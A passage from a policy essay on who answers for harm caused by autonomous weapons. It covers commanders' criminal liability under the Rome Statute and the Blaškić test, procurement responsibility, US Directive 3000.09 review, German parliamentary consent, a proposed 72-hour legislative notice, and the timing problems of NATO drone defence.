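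A new officer takes over as the system moves from one stage of its life to the next, for example from acquisition into service. Each handover must be in writing, and the outgoing officer must first explain the risks and controls to the successor. Everyone involved remains accountable for their earlier contribution. An investigator could therefore follow the documents back from the strike to the people who accepted the system's weaknesses.

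This rule only partly supports the view. The department's examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who work on equipment rather than command troops in the field. The policy does not exclude a field commander, but it defines the officer as the person accountable for the capability at its current stage, which is different from being accountable for a particular attack. The rule is also administrative and creates no criminal offence.

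Some electronic warfare systems, which jam or deceive enemy sensors and radios, learn in the field. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* argues that nobody can achieve the required traceability between such a system's inputs and outputs. If that is right, the officer would have to accept accountability for behaviour that nobody can fully reconstruct. The department could answer that such a system is not ready for use, but this would mean giving up equipment that an enemy may have.

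### What a court can convict a commander of

Criminal liability is much narrower than accountability, and it takes two forms that writers on autonomous weapons often run together.

The first is direct liability for the commander's own act. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon to kill civilians commits a war crime. An officer who orders someone else to commit a war crime is liable under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), if the crime takes place or someone attempts it. Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor and former army lawyer, considers this part of the law uncontroversial. He writes in *Autonomous weapons systems* (2016) that commanders who intend a violation are personally responsible whatever weapon they choose.

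Commanders would not be directly liable for most of the accidents people fear, because the war crime of attacking civilians requires an intention to direct the attack at them. A commander who meant to shoot down drones, and had reason to think the battery would do so, did not have that intention.

The second form is command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for crimes that they failed to prevent or punish. Under Article 28(a) of the Rome Statute, prosecutors must prove all of the following against a military commander:

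1. Forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction.
2. The accused was a military commander or effectively acted as one.
3. The accused had effective command and control, or effective authority and control, over those forces.
4. The crime resulted from the accused's failure to exercise proper control over them.
5. The accused knew, or owing to the circumstances at the time should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit such crimes.
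6. The accused failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them to the authorities for investigation and prosecution.

The United States and Turkey have not joined the Rome Statute, so whether an allied commander could face the ICC depends partly on the commander's nationality and on where the attack took place.

### "Should have known" and the Blaškić appeal

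The fifth element is broader than the equivalent rule at an earlier court, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). The ICTY's leading case on that rule concerned Tihomir Blaškić, who commanded Bosnian Croat forces in central Bosnia in the 1990s. Soldiers allegedly committed the crimes, so the case is evidence about the legal test, not about autonomous weapons. The appeal judgment, ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Tihomir Blaskic* (2004), imposed a new sentence of nine years, according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Tihomir Blaškić*.

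The tribunal's statute covered a superior who "knew or had reason to know" of crimes by subordinates. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) explains that the trial judges took this to mean "should have known". The appeal judges rejected that reading and refused to convict commanders for negligence alone. They required that information putting the superior on notice of offences was actually available to him.

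The information need not be detailed. *Had reason to know standard*, an entry in the case-law database of IRMCT, the successor to the Yugoslav and Rwandan tribunals, quotes a ruling that general information is enough if it puts the superior on notice of possible unlawful acts. In a judgment on Augustin Bizimungu, a Rwandan general, the judges considered whether the information was "sufficiently alarming" to warn him of the risk of similar crimes, according to the Case Matrix Network, which collects rulings on international crimes.

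For example, a report of earlier crimes that lay unread in the commander's own files could put the commander on notice under the Blaškić test. If the report was at another headquarters and the commander never asked for it, the test would probably not be met, but an ICC prosecutor could still argue that the commander should have known. So the ICC's wording gives commanders a stronger reason to ask questions.

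Malik and colleagues conclude from Blaškić that knowing what an autonomous system could do is not enough to make its commander liable. They rely on the appeal judges' remark that knowledge of any risk, however low, does not suffice. That remark comes from the judgment's section on ordering crimes, where the judges required awareness of a substantial likelihood that a crime would be committed, so it is more relevant to a commander who orders autonomous mode than to one who fails to supervise subordinates. Malik and colleagues' main conclusion does not depend on the remark, because the command responsibility test also required notice of offences.

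### Can a machine be a subordinate?

Both versions of the test concern crimes by subordinates, which is a bigger problem for the view than the difference between the versions. A machine cannot form a criminal intention. If it kills a civilian by mistake and no human intended or knowingly accepted the death, there may be no crime for which the commander could share the blame, and the case would then fail at the first element of Article 28.

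Corn calls soldiers autonomous weapon systems in their own right, because they reason for themselves in battle and no commander can be certain what they will do. The law allows them to carry weapons because they serve under a commander who trains them, sets an example and punishes misconduct. Command responsibility gives commanders a personal reason to do this well.

A commander has no such influence over a machine's software. Corn compares the weapon to a replacement soldier sent into battle straight from basic training, but says even this comparison is too generous. The recruit starts to absorb the unit's habits on arrival, while the machine keeps the reasoning it came with.

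Command responsibility still covers the people who operate the machine. If an operator recognises a civilian aircraft on the screen and deliberately lets the battery fire, the operator may have committed a crime. A commander who knew the operator had done this before and did nothing would be liable like any other superior.

Miller uses command responsibility as a model for how commanders should treat the weapon. They must restrict it sensibly, report its errors and have them investigated. This works well as a standard of conduct. But Miller also writes that a commander who failed to take the necessary measures could be criminally liable for the weapon's inappropriate use of force. He does not explain how a machine's error can count as a subordinate's crime.

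### The commander who knew only the error rate

The hardest case for this view is a commander who knew that the system sometimes made mistakes but had no warning of the one that occurred. Suppose tests found that the battery in the border example mistakes 1 in 100 civilian light aircraft for a drone, and two such aircraft cross the strip each night. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 2 per cent on a single night and about 87 per cent over 100 nights.

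A commander who leaves the battery in autonomous mode all season can therefore expect it to shoot down a civilian aircraft at some point, but will not know beforehand which aircraft or on which night.

Miller answers that the commander must act on the error rate. The known rate determines where and when the weapon may lawfully be used, and a commander who ignores it has failed to take feasible precautions. Given the figures above, leaving the strip open to light aircraft all season would be hard to defend. An inquiry could find serious fault with that decision without showing that the commander foresaw this particular death.

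A criminal court would probably still acquit the commander, because even an 87 per cent chance of an accident over a season is not notice that subordinates are about to commit a crime. A state's own military law may punish negligence or dereliction of duty, so national discipline is more likely than a trial in The Hague.

Miller accepts, however, that a commander who took every reasonable measure would not be liable if the weapon made an error that no test had revealed. He compares this to a fault that makes a satellite-guided bomb hit a civilian building, which is tragic but probably not a violation of the law. He adds that such an error can be unforeseeable only once. After that, the commander must have the error investigated and take steps to prevent another, and may be criminally liable for carrying on as before.

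That seems right for a bomb with a stable design. "Once" is less clear for software that changes, because each update can bring a new kind of mistake. In an alliance, the first error may also have occurred in another country's battery. If that country doesn't share its accident data, an allied commander may repeat the mistake without having had a chance to learn from it.

Investigators may also fail to find the cause. Miller acknowledges that it was difficult and perhaps impossible to work out why an AI system acted as it did. He thinks that without an explanation, commanders would probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it. But if the battery were protecting a town during a drone attack, a commander would be under great pressure to keep using it as before.

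### Moving the duty back to those who approve the weapon

Even if the commander did everything reasonable, someone else may have failed to do so. Corn argues that for truly autonomous weapons the decisive choices come during development and purchase, because the field commander can do little more than launch the weapon within its approved uses and trust that it works. Responsibility should therefore shift to the military or civilian official who approved the weapon for service, which Corn calls "procurement responsibility".

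Under Corn's proposed test, an official who approves an autonomous weapon is criminally responsible if the weapon violates the law and the approval process was objectively inadequate to ensure that it would comply. Corn wants decision-makers to bear the blame, rather than technicians or legal advisers, so that those who can refuse approval have a personal reason to be careful.

In Corn's view, an adequate process starts with a precise statement of the weapon's task and purpose. Lawyers can then judge the weapon for that use, and commanders can see which uses nobody has approved. The state must also set standards for legal compliance and refuse to field a weapon that does not meet them. These standards should be higher than those for a soldier, partly because the commander cannot correct the weapon later. Corn also expects experts to find flaws in software more reliably than anyone can find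 hidden flaws in a person.

That last expectation now looks optimistic, given Miller's point about how hard AI systems are to explain. An official can hardly be blamed for missing a flaw that no available test would have found. Corn's proposal reduces the number of cases in which nobody is accountable, but it cannot eliminate them.

Corn acknowledges that the proposal is a reform that current doctrine will not support. Command responsibility depends on authority over subordinates, and procurement officials rarely command anyone. Civilian officials are also harder to hold responsible, because Article 28(b) of the Rome Statute requires that a civilian superior knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

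Miller reaches a more modest version of this view under existing rules. If a higher headquarters wrongly assessed the weapon's reliability and a field commander relied on that assessment, the superior may face discipline for failing to train subordinates properly. The field commander may still be at fault if there was good reason to doubt the assessment.

Corn says that field commanders have little influence over an autonomous weapon, but the case for weapons control statuses treats their choice of status as the controlling judgement. The two can be reconciled by asking where the error arose. If the commander used the weapon in conditions for which nobody had approved or tested it, the commander should answer. If it failed in conditions for which it was approved, those who tested and approved it should answer first.

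Filler similarly holds developers responsible for foreseeable design flaws, operators for judgement in context, commanders for authorising the weapon's use and states for the legal framework. He also warns commanders not to use certification as an excuse. If a system trained to recognise hostile behaviour in cities flags ordinary farmers in the countryside, he blames the person who relied on its certification without considering the new setting.

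Shifting the duty from the commander who uses a weapon to the official who approved it may also shift it to a different government. Corn wrote in 2016 that very few states had a robust programme for legal review of new weapons, perhaps because buyers assumed that the producing country had already checked them. In an alliance, a commander may rely on the lending state's review, which may itself rely on the producer's.

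### The view's answer in the border example

Under this view, the commander from state B is the first to answer in the border example, because the council had only permitted autonomous mode and the commander chose to use it that night. Investigators would ask which weapons control status the commander had set, what the test results showed about light aircraft, and whether anyone had asked state C about civilian flights in the strip.

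If the tests had shown that the battery could confuse slow aircraft with drones, the commander should have asked for the strip to be closed or insisted that a person confirm slow targets. A commander who did neither should expect to lose the post, and state B could bring disciplinary proceedings. A conviction under Article 28 would be unlikely because nothing in the example suggests that the crew committed a crime.

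If the test reports did not mention light aircraft, much of the blame would shift to state A, whose officials accepted the system for service. Under the Australian model, an Accountable Officer would have signed for the system's limits, so investigators would know whom to ask. But that officer would owe an explanation to state A's defence ministry, not to the dead pilot's government or the alliance. The commander would still have to explain why they used the battery near civilian flights without asking how it handled them.

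If the battery stayed in the same mode after the first accident, with the strip still open, and shot down a second light aircraft a month later, the commander could no longer call the error unforeseeable.

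## The view that political bodies should approve and review

Even if state B dismissed the commander in the border example, nobody would have examined whether the allies should have allowed an autonomous battery near civilian flights. Supporters of political control argue that this decision belongs to governments and legislatures, because it means weighing the safety of a town against the lives of people flying past it. They think political bodies should set the terms before anyone uses the weapon and examine the results afterwards. Their argument draws on an older debate about how closely elected leaders should supervise their armed forces.

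### How closely should politicians watch their generals?

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the American political scientist Samuel Huntington argued for leaving officers considerable freedom. He saw officers as a profession with its own expertise, much like doctors, and thought they should decide how to fight a war once politicians had decided what it was for. He argued that if politicians respected this separate military sphere, officers would obey them and stay out of politics.

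The choice of autonomous mode for one night determines how much danger civilians face. This makes it hard to describe as purely technical, although under Huntington's division it looks like a technical matter for the commander.

Eliot Cohen, an American historian of strategy, argued in *Supreme Command* (2002) that no one can separate the political and military spheres in wartime, because small military details can have large political effects. He studied Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, who all questioned their generals persistently about methods as well as aims. Cohen called this an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly but the civilian has the final word. Because he chose leaders who had won their wars, his cases show that close questioning can work but do not show how often it does.

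A minister doesn't need an engineering degree to ask how often an air defence battery mistakes light aircraft for drones, or why the airspace is still open. However, while Churchill could make a general explain his own reasoning, a commander may not be able to explain a machine's choice.

### Feaver's condition for obedience

Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) treats civilian control as a problem of delegation. Civilians give the military a task, decide how closely to monitor it, and punish officers who do something else. Feaver calls it "working" when officers do what the civilians want and "shirking" when they follow their own preferences, even if that means fighting harder than ministers wanted.

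In simplified form, officers obey when

d × p × c > b

Here b is what officers gain by doing things their own way, d is the chance that civilians find out, p is the chance that civilians then punish them, and c is what they lose if punished. Suppose that b is 1 and c is 10, in arbitrary units. If d is 0.5 and p is 0.4, the expected punishment is 2, so officers do better to obey. If d falls to 0.2, the expected punishment is only 0.8, so they do better to shirk.

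Feaver counts rules of engagement as a form of monitoring, because civilians learn what is happening in the field when a commander asks to change a rule.

The commander in the border example delegates the task again, this time to a machine. The machine gains nothing by disobeying and loses nothing if punished, so Feaver's condition cannot apply to it. When it kills the wrong people, that is an error rather than shirking. Civilians can reduce such errors by testing the machine, restricting it or taking it out of service.

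The condition still applies to the commander, but the machine's errors make carelessness harder to detect. Suppose the battery shoots down a civilian aircraft in 2 per cent of deployments when the commander takes every precaution, and in 3 per cent when the commander takes none. If ministers punish every commander whose battery does this, taking precautions lowers the risk of punishment by only one percentage point. The threat would work only if the punishment were more than 100 times as burdensome to the commander as the precautions.

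Ministers can avoid this problem by checking the precautions directly. They can then punish a careless commander even if nothing has gone wrong, and spare a careful one who was unlucky. This argument extends Feaver's model beyond the human agents he built it for, but it gives supporters of political review a good reason to examine how people approved and set up a weapon as well as what it hit.

### Legal review of new weapons

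Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target.

For an autonomous weapon, the answer to the last of these questions depends heavily on test results and on where the state plans to use it. A low error rate over open sea is not good evidence that the weapon will make few errors near a border that light aircraft cross every night.

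Article 36 of Additional Protocol I leaves the method of review to each state and does not create an outside reviewer or require states to publish their findings. Malik and colleagues note that no state has publicly disclosed an Article 36 review of an AI-driven cyber tool. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its policy requires legal reviews of new weapons.

### Senior review under Directive 3000.09

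The US Department of Defense adds a check for autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last reissued in January 2023. The directive determines which weapons need extra scrutiny but, as Lawfare points out, does not ban any type.

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon at each of two stages.

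| Stage | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Before fielding (entry into service) | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |

The under secretaries are civilians whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, and the vice chairman is the country's second most senior officer. This makes the review political, but it takes place entirely within the executive. A later version of the weapon must go through both stages again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

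Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend occupied bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or mass attacks, if an operator supervises them and their intended targets are objects rather than people
- weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, under the same two conditions
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of jamming, against objects

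Exempt weapons still go through the department's ordinary procurement checks. The directive does not cover mines or cyber capabilities. It also does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, as Human Rights Watch (2023) points out in a critique that calls for transparent reviews and few waivers.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review when there is an urgent military need. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that the Pentagon had earlier said no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review, although later statements were more ambiguous. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped or changed a weapon.

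The directive also covers use in much less detail than development. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists requirements for training and for screens that trained operators can readily understand. But Deveraux argues in *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026) that commanders get little guidance on when, where and how to employ an autonomous weapon. Deveraux, writing for a US Army research institute, wants certified planners, a checklist of restrictions for each mission, and a database of mishaps like the one the department keeps for aviation safety. Allied commanders would also benefit from the database if they had access to it.

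### A directive under revision

The 2023 directive may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline at 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

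*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) had already recommended a review every two or three years because the technology was moving faster than the policy. Annual reviews suit software that changes quickly, but they also give each administration regular chances to loosen the rules.

In a letter his office published, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the Pentagon would protect American troops, allied forces and civilians in host countries if it quickly revised its directive on autonomous weapons. He warned against shortening tests and weakening human judgement. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said the directive had always kept a human operator "in the loop". This is misleading, because the 2023 text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and provides for weapons that attack without further input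 from an operator.

Definitions determine which weapons officials review. The CSIS analysis argues for treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours updating the existing terms.

Congress could make the basic standard harder to change by writing it into law, because the department can rewrite its own directive but would need Congress to repeal a statute. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would do this with the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Officials would still decide which level is appropriate.

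Evidence on how the Pentagon applies its own AI guidance is discouraging. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of them said their project's requirements did not match the department's responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its 10 authorised posts.

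The survey covered a small share of more than 300 projects, and some of the 10 were at an early stage or not weapons. It also concerned a 2021 memo on AI rather than the directive. Even so, if nobody monitors a system in service, the officials who approved it may never learn that it was a mistake to approve it.

The department is trying to approve defences against drones more quickly. A memo Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026 sets a 10-day target for legal reviews of these weapons once lawyers have the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation, which makes refusing more trouble. The memo does not change the rules on using the weapons.

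The plan for a new Autonomous Warfare Command tests how much Congress can control. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials planned to discuss some of the command's powers with Congress by 31 December 2026. According to the memo, the secretary could delegate powers he already had if Congress did not pass a law. If a legislature takes too long, the executive may go ahead without it.

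### Consent in Germany

A lawful and well-tested weapon can still be the wrong one for a particular mission, so some legislatures review the operation itself. Germany has one of the strongest laws of this kind. In 1994 its Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government needs the Bundestag's consent for armed operations abroad, and the Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005 set out the procedure.

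The government's request must describe the mission, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, the planned duration and the cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it. Under a shorter procedure for minor deployments, consent is automatic unless a parliamentary group or 5 per cent of members ask for a debate within seven days. The Bundestag can also withdraw its consent later.

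Alliance membership does not remove the duty to seek parliamentary consent. In 2003 German crew members flew in NATO surveillance aircraft over Turkey without a Bundestag vote, because the government considered the flights routine. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2008 that the government should have asked for consent, since there was a concrete prospect that the crews would be drawn into fighting. Because people operated these aircraft, the case is evidence about consent but not about autonomous weapons.

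In an emergency, the German government may deploy forces before the Bundestag consents. In a 2015 case about a military evacuation from Libya, the Federal Constitutional Court held that if an urgent operation ends before the Bundestag can deal with it, the government must inform members promptly and fully but need not seek their consent. An autonomous weapon could finish a short operation long before any parliament meets, and members would then receive a report without having voted.

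The act also defines a deployment by whether soldiers are involved. Someone has to launch an autonomous drone, so the Bundestag could probably insist on a vote, but the wording predates weapons that can cross a border on their own.

American practice shows why such wording matters. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to withdraw forces from hostilities after 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension, unless Congress authorises them to stay. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that the American part in NATO's air campaign over Libya, which included strikes by remotely piloted drones, did not amount to hostilities, partly because American forces faced little danger. Governments could use that argument more often if they deployed autonomous forces.

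### Notice to the US Congress

American law relies more on notifying Congress of individual operations than on seeking its consent. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military operations*, the secretary of defense must notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 48 hours after such an operation. Malik and colleagues describe this category as built around operations to kill or capture specific people. An autonomous weapon that searches for a type of vehicle does not fit easily into that category.

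Malik and colleagues contrast this deadline with the quarterly briefings the same committees receive on offensive cyber operations. They see a serious gap, because a quarterly summary comes too late for anyone to question a particular deployment.

Malik and colleagues identify a real gap but overstate it, because their comparison leaves out two other provisions. The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military cyber operations* also requires written notice within 48 hours, and its *Notification requirements for cyber weapons* applies the same deadline to the use of an approved cyber capability as a weapon. Both provisions have exceptions. Ali (2019) argues in *The Bloody Nose* that the rule on sensitive cyber operations does not cover some preparatory work that forces do in cyberspace before a conventional attack.

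Congress has also legislated specifically on autonomous weapons. The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about changes to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days. The act for 2025 requires the Pentagon to report annually, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. These reports cover the weapons in general, but may not cover the particular operation in which one killed someone.

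### The 72-hour proposal

In October 2026 Malik and colleagues proposed that governments be required to notify a legislature of each deployment of offensive cyber systems that can start operations without a human approving each operation and that could affect civilian infrastructure. The government would have to notify a legislative committee with access to secret material within 72 hours of authorising such a system.

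In the notice, the government would confirm that it has established who deployed and commanded the system and has assessed whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate. It would also identify the scope of the targets and the foreseeable side effects. The committee would then publish a redacted finding. It would have no veto, and because the notice period starts at authorisation, the system might act before the committee hears about it.

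A government could satisfy such a rule by filing a form with no substance. Malik and colleagues would therefore let the committee hold closed sessions to question the officials who carried out the internal review. They reason that keeping a false story consistent under repeated questioning is harder than writing a false notice. They acknowledge that they know of no direct test of this idea in the oversight of secret operations.

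Their historical evidence is three cyber operations: Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment; NotPetya, a destructive Russian attack; and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American infrastructure. They found no legislative review before any of them. But three cases cannot support their broader claim that no legislature has ever reviewed such a weapon in advance, especially since any review would probably have been secret. They also describe Stuxnet as human-supervised, so it is a weak example of autonomy.

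### Six committees, and at most one that could be told

Malik and colleagues scored six oversight bodies on their legal access to secrets, power to compel evidence, closed sessions, power to publish findings and remit over AI or cyber operations. Five have some access to secret material and can meet in private. But most of the laws that grant this access also keep particular operations away from the committee.

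| Body | Main obstacle to receiving a 72-hour notice, according to Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|
| UK: Intelligence and Security Committee | It can examine an operation only if the committee and the prime minister agree that the operation is no longer under way |
| US: House and Senate intelligence committees | They receive notice of covert action, but not automatically of operations under military command |
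| India: Standing Committee on Defence | It has no legal right to secret operational briefings |
| Germany: Parliamentary Oversight Panel | It oversees the intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units, and the government can refuse some information |
| France: Parliamentary Delegation on Intelligence | The law withholds current operations and the government's instructions about them |
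| Australia: Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |

They conclude that at most one of the six, the American pair, could lawfully receive the notice today, and only for covert action. They think governments gave committees access to secrets on the understanding that the committees would not interfere with ongoing operations.

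This finding is useful but probably too strict. The British statute also allows the committee to consider an operation if the prime minister asks it to or if an agency volunteers the information. The British government could therefore lawfully choose to send the notice, although the committee could not demand it.

The choice of committees also matters, because all but the Indian one specialise in intelligence, while armed forces would use most autonomous weapons. Germany's intelligence panel scores badly, but the Bundestag votes on armed deployments, and its defence committee has the powers of a committee of inquiry. In the United States, the defence committees already receive the 48-hour notices.

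To check their scores, Malik and colleagues had three separate instances of a large language model answer the same five questions, plus a sixth about whether the body may lawfully receive material on a current or proposed operation. All three agreed on 30 of the 36 answers. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.82 overall but only 0.24 for the power to compel evidence.

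This agreement is weak evidence that the scores are correct. Instances of one model share the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes, so they are less independent than three lawyers would be. They also worked from the laws that Malik and colleagues had named, so they were unlikely to notice a missing one. Their answers matched the researchers' scores exactly in only 53 per cent of cases, although 94 per cent were within one step. Malik and colleagues say that the check cannot replace a second human coder.

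Malik and colleagues model their reform on Canada, whose committee they discussed but did not score. The committee can review any national security activity unless the operation is still under way and the minister decides that a review would be harmful. The minister must give reasons, and can block the review only until the operation ends. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to notify the committee at the start, so that someone outside the executive has a record while the review is delayed.

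### Secrecy, evasion and speed

Governments are likely to object that such notices would endanger secret operations. Malik and colleagues reply that a government would only have to confirm that it had done an internal review and state its conclusion on proportionality, without handing over the evidence. This understates their proposal, which also requires the government to disclose the scope of the targets and the expected side effects, both of which would help an enemy. Their better answer is that some committees already handle such secrets in closed sessions.

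Evasion is harder to prevent. If the duty began only when officials concluded that a commander was responsible for the system, they could avoid it by never reaching that conclusion. Malik and colleagues accept this and would tie the duty to the authorisation. But the proposal exempts defensive systems, so a government could still avoid the duty by calling an operation defensive. It could also authorise a whole campaign once and notify the committee only once. Lawmakers would need to define "defensive" and "authorisation" tightly.

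The objection about speed applies to approval more than to notice. Commanders don't have to wait for a committee that can be told up to three days after the operation. Requiring senior approval for each attack would make them wait, and Deveraux warns against keeping the authority to launch autonomous weapons at unnecessarily high levels. Annett and Giordano accept that human judgement causes some delay, but argue that the time allows people to assess proportionality and the risk to civilians, which machines cannot yet do.

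A council or legislature can decide weeks beforehand which targets, places and levels of civilian risk it will accept, so supporters of political control do not have to insist that it approve every shot. Allied governments have sometimes gone further by reviewing individual targets, as in NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, but people chose those targets and there was time to discuss them.

Approval can also weaken later review. In Feaver's terms, p falls when the civilians who would punish a mistake had approved the plan that led to it, because punishing the commander draws attention to their own decision. This is a reason to have different people approve and review. For example, ministers could approve the weapon's use, and opposition members could have a strong role in the inquiry.

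### What the governments would have to explain after the border shooting

On this view, the governments that allowed autonomous mode in the border example must answer for the risk they accepted, and the commander must answer for staying within their limits. State A's defence minister would have to explain to the legislature why the government lent the battery without a caveat and what its lawyers knew about light aircraft. Ministers from states B and C would face questions about the rule they approved in the council, and state C's minister would also have to explain why the strip stayed open to civilian flights.

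Existing procedures might have caught the danger, but none was certain to. If state A applied the American directive, the battery could have been exempt from senior review as a supervised defence against drones, provided it was protecting an occupied base. The exemption would probably not have applied if it was protecting open countryside. Under a law like Germany's, members of parliament would have voted on the mission, the area and the force's capabilities, but the request might not have mentioned autonomous mode. The 72-hour proposal would not have helped, because it covers neither physical weapons nor defensive ones.

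After the shooting, each legislature could question only its own ministers. State B's legislators might never see the battery's data, and state A's might never see the orders the allied commander gave. NATO's Parliamentary Assembly brings together legislators from all member countries, but it cannot compel any government to give evidence. A joint inquiry would therefore depend on the governments' willingness to share their records.

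The council could change the rule so that a person must confirm any slow target before the battery fires, but a single government could block the change. State A could immediately impose the same limit on its own battery through a national caveat.

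## The view that commanders need authority in advance

Allies need days or weeks to change a rule of engagement, but a drone can reach a town within minutes of crossing the border. Supporters of advance delegation therefore want governments to decide beforehand which circumstances justify an attack, and let commanders act in those circumstances without asking again. Most accept that politicians should set the terms, but they disagree with supporters of political control about how much a commander must refer back to politicians once drones are in the air.

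### A time budget for 30 kilometres

Suppose a town lies 30 km inside an ally's border and radar first detects a drone as it crosses. A propeller-driven attack drone, such as the Russian Geran-2, flies at about 180 km/h and reaches the town in about 10 minutes. A jet-powered drone flying at about 500 km/h takes about three and a half minutes.

The defenders need part of that time for other tasks. As a rough illustration, it might take one minute to detect the drone and establish its track, and 30 seconds for an interceptor to reach it. Identification might take one minute from radar data, or six if a pilot has to fly close enough to see the object. These figures are assumptions, and the real ones depend on the radar, the terrain and the weapon.

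| | Drone at 180 km/h | Drone at 500 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cross 30 km | 10 min | 3 min 36 s |
| Left for a decision after radar identification | 7 min 30 s | 1 min 6 s |
| Left for a decision after visual identification | 2 min 30 s | None (3 min 54 s too late) |

NATO allies differ in the same way as the last two rows. Some let their forces fire on radar readings, while others require visual confirmation, as Euronews reported.

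The North Atlantic Council cannot decide within any of these times, because even an emergency meeting takes hours to arrange. A single capital is faster. If a duty minister needs five minutes to take a call, hear the facts and answer, she cannot decide about the fast drone in time, but she can decide about the slow one with two and a half minutes to spare, as long as radar identification is enough.

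Large numbers make the problem worse. If ten fast drones arrive together, an officer who has 66 seconds to consider them one by one has less than seven seconds for each. Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, who chairs NATO's Military Committee, said in May 2026 that drones and AI had cut the time from detection to attack to minutes or even seconds, according to a NATO transcript (2026).

But the result also depends on where the radar picks up the drone. If it detects the fast drone 60 km before the border, the defenders gain more than seven minutes, enough for the call to the minister. Better sensors can therefore provide some of the benefit that supporters expect from advance permission, although low-flying drones are hard to detect from far away.

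### The incursions that led to the 2026 change

NATO changed its air defence arrangements in 2026 after a series of incursions in which crewed fighter jets shot down drones. These incidents therefore show how allies delegate authority to people, not to autonomous weapons.

Overnight on 9–10 September 2025, drones entered Poland, which reported 19 violations to the UN Security Council. Polish and Dutch jets shot down at least three, according to DroneXL (2026), a trade site. Later that month three Russian MiG-31 fighters spent about 12 minutes in Estonian airspace. In March 2026 NATO air defences intercepted Iranian ballistic missiles over Turkey four times. On 29 May a Geran-2 drone hit a block of flats in Galați, Romania, and hurt two residents. It had been in the country's airspace for about four minutes, so a five-minute call to a minister would have been too slow.

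Allies take turns sending fighters to NATO's Baltic air policing mission, which began in 2004 and did not fire a shot for 22 years. Its jets then shot down a drone over Estonia on 19 May 2026 and another over Latvia on 8 June, according to Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*. Digi24's *NATO anunță că va extinde misiunea de poliție aeriană din regiunea baltică* reports that both drones were Ukrainian, and attributes most of the recent incursions to Ukrainian drones that Russian jamming had pushed off course. A permission limited to "hostile" drones might not have covered either of them, though a stray drone carrying explosives can kill people wherever it lands.

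### What SACEUR asked for and what the allies approved

General Alexus Grynkewich, the American officer serving as SACEUR, presented the 32 allied ambassadors with proposals for more flexibility in early 2026. Politico reported on the proposals on 12 June, citing two NATO diplomats and an alliance official. Other outlets then gave conflicting summaries of its report.

Natoaktual, a Czech news site, wrote that SACEUR would be able to order shoot-downs without waiting for individual governments' political consent. The longer summary in European Pravda's *ЗМІ* (2026) describes narrower powers. SACEUR could move air defence assets around the alliance and set their readiness levels without formal approval, and NATO's missile defences would become part of the air policing missions. NV's *NATO mulls elevating command authority to shoot down drones* quotes Politico's English wording, which also refers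 to shifting assets and setting alert levels, so the narrower account is the better guide to the June proposal.

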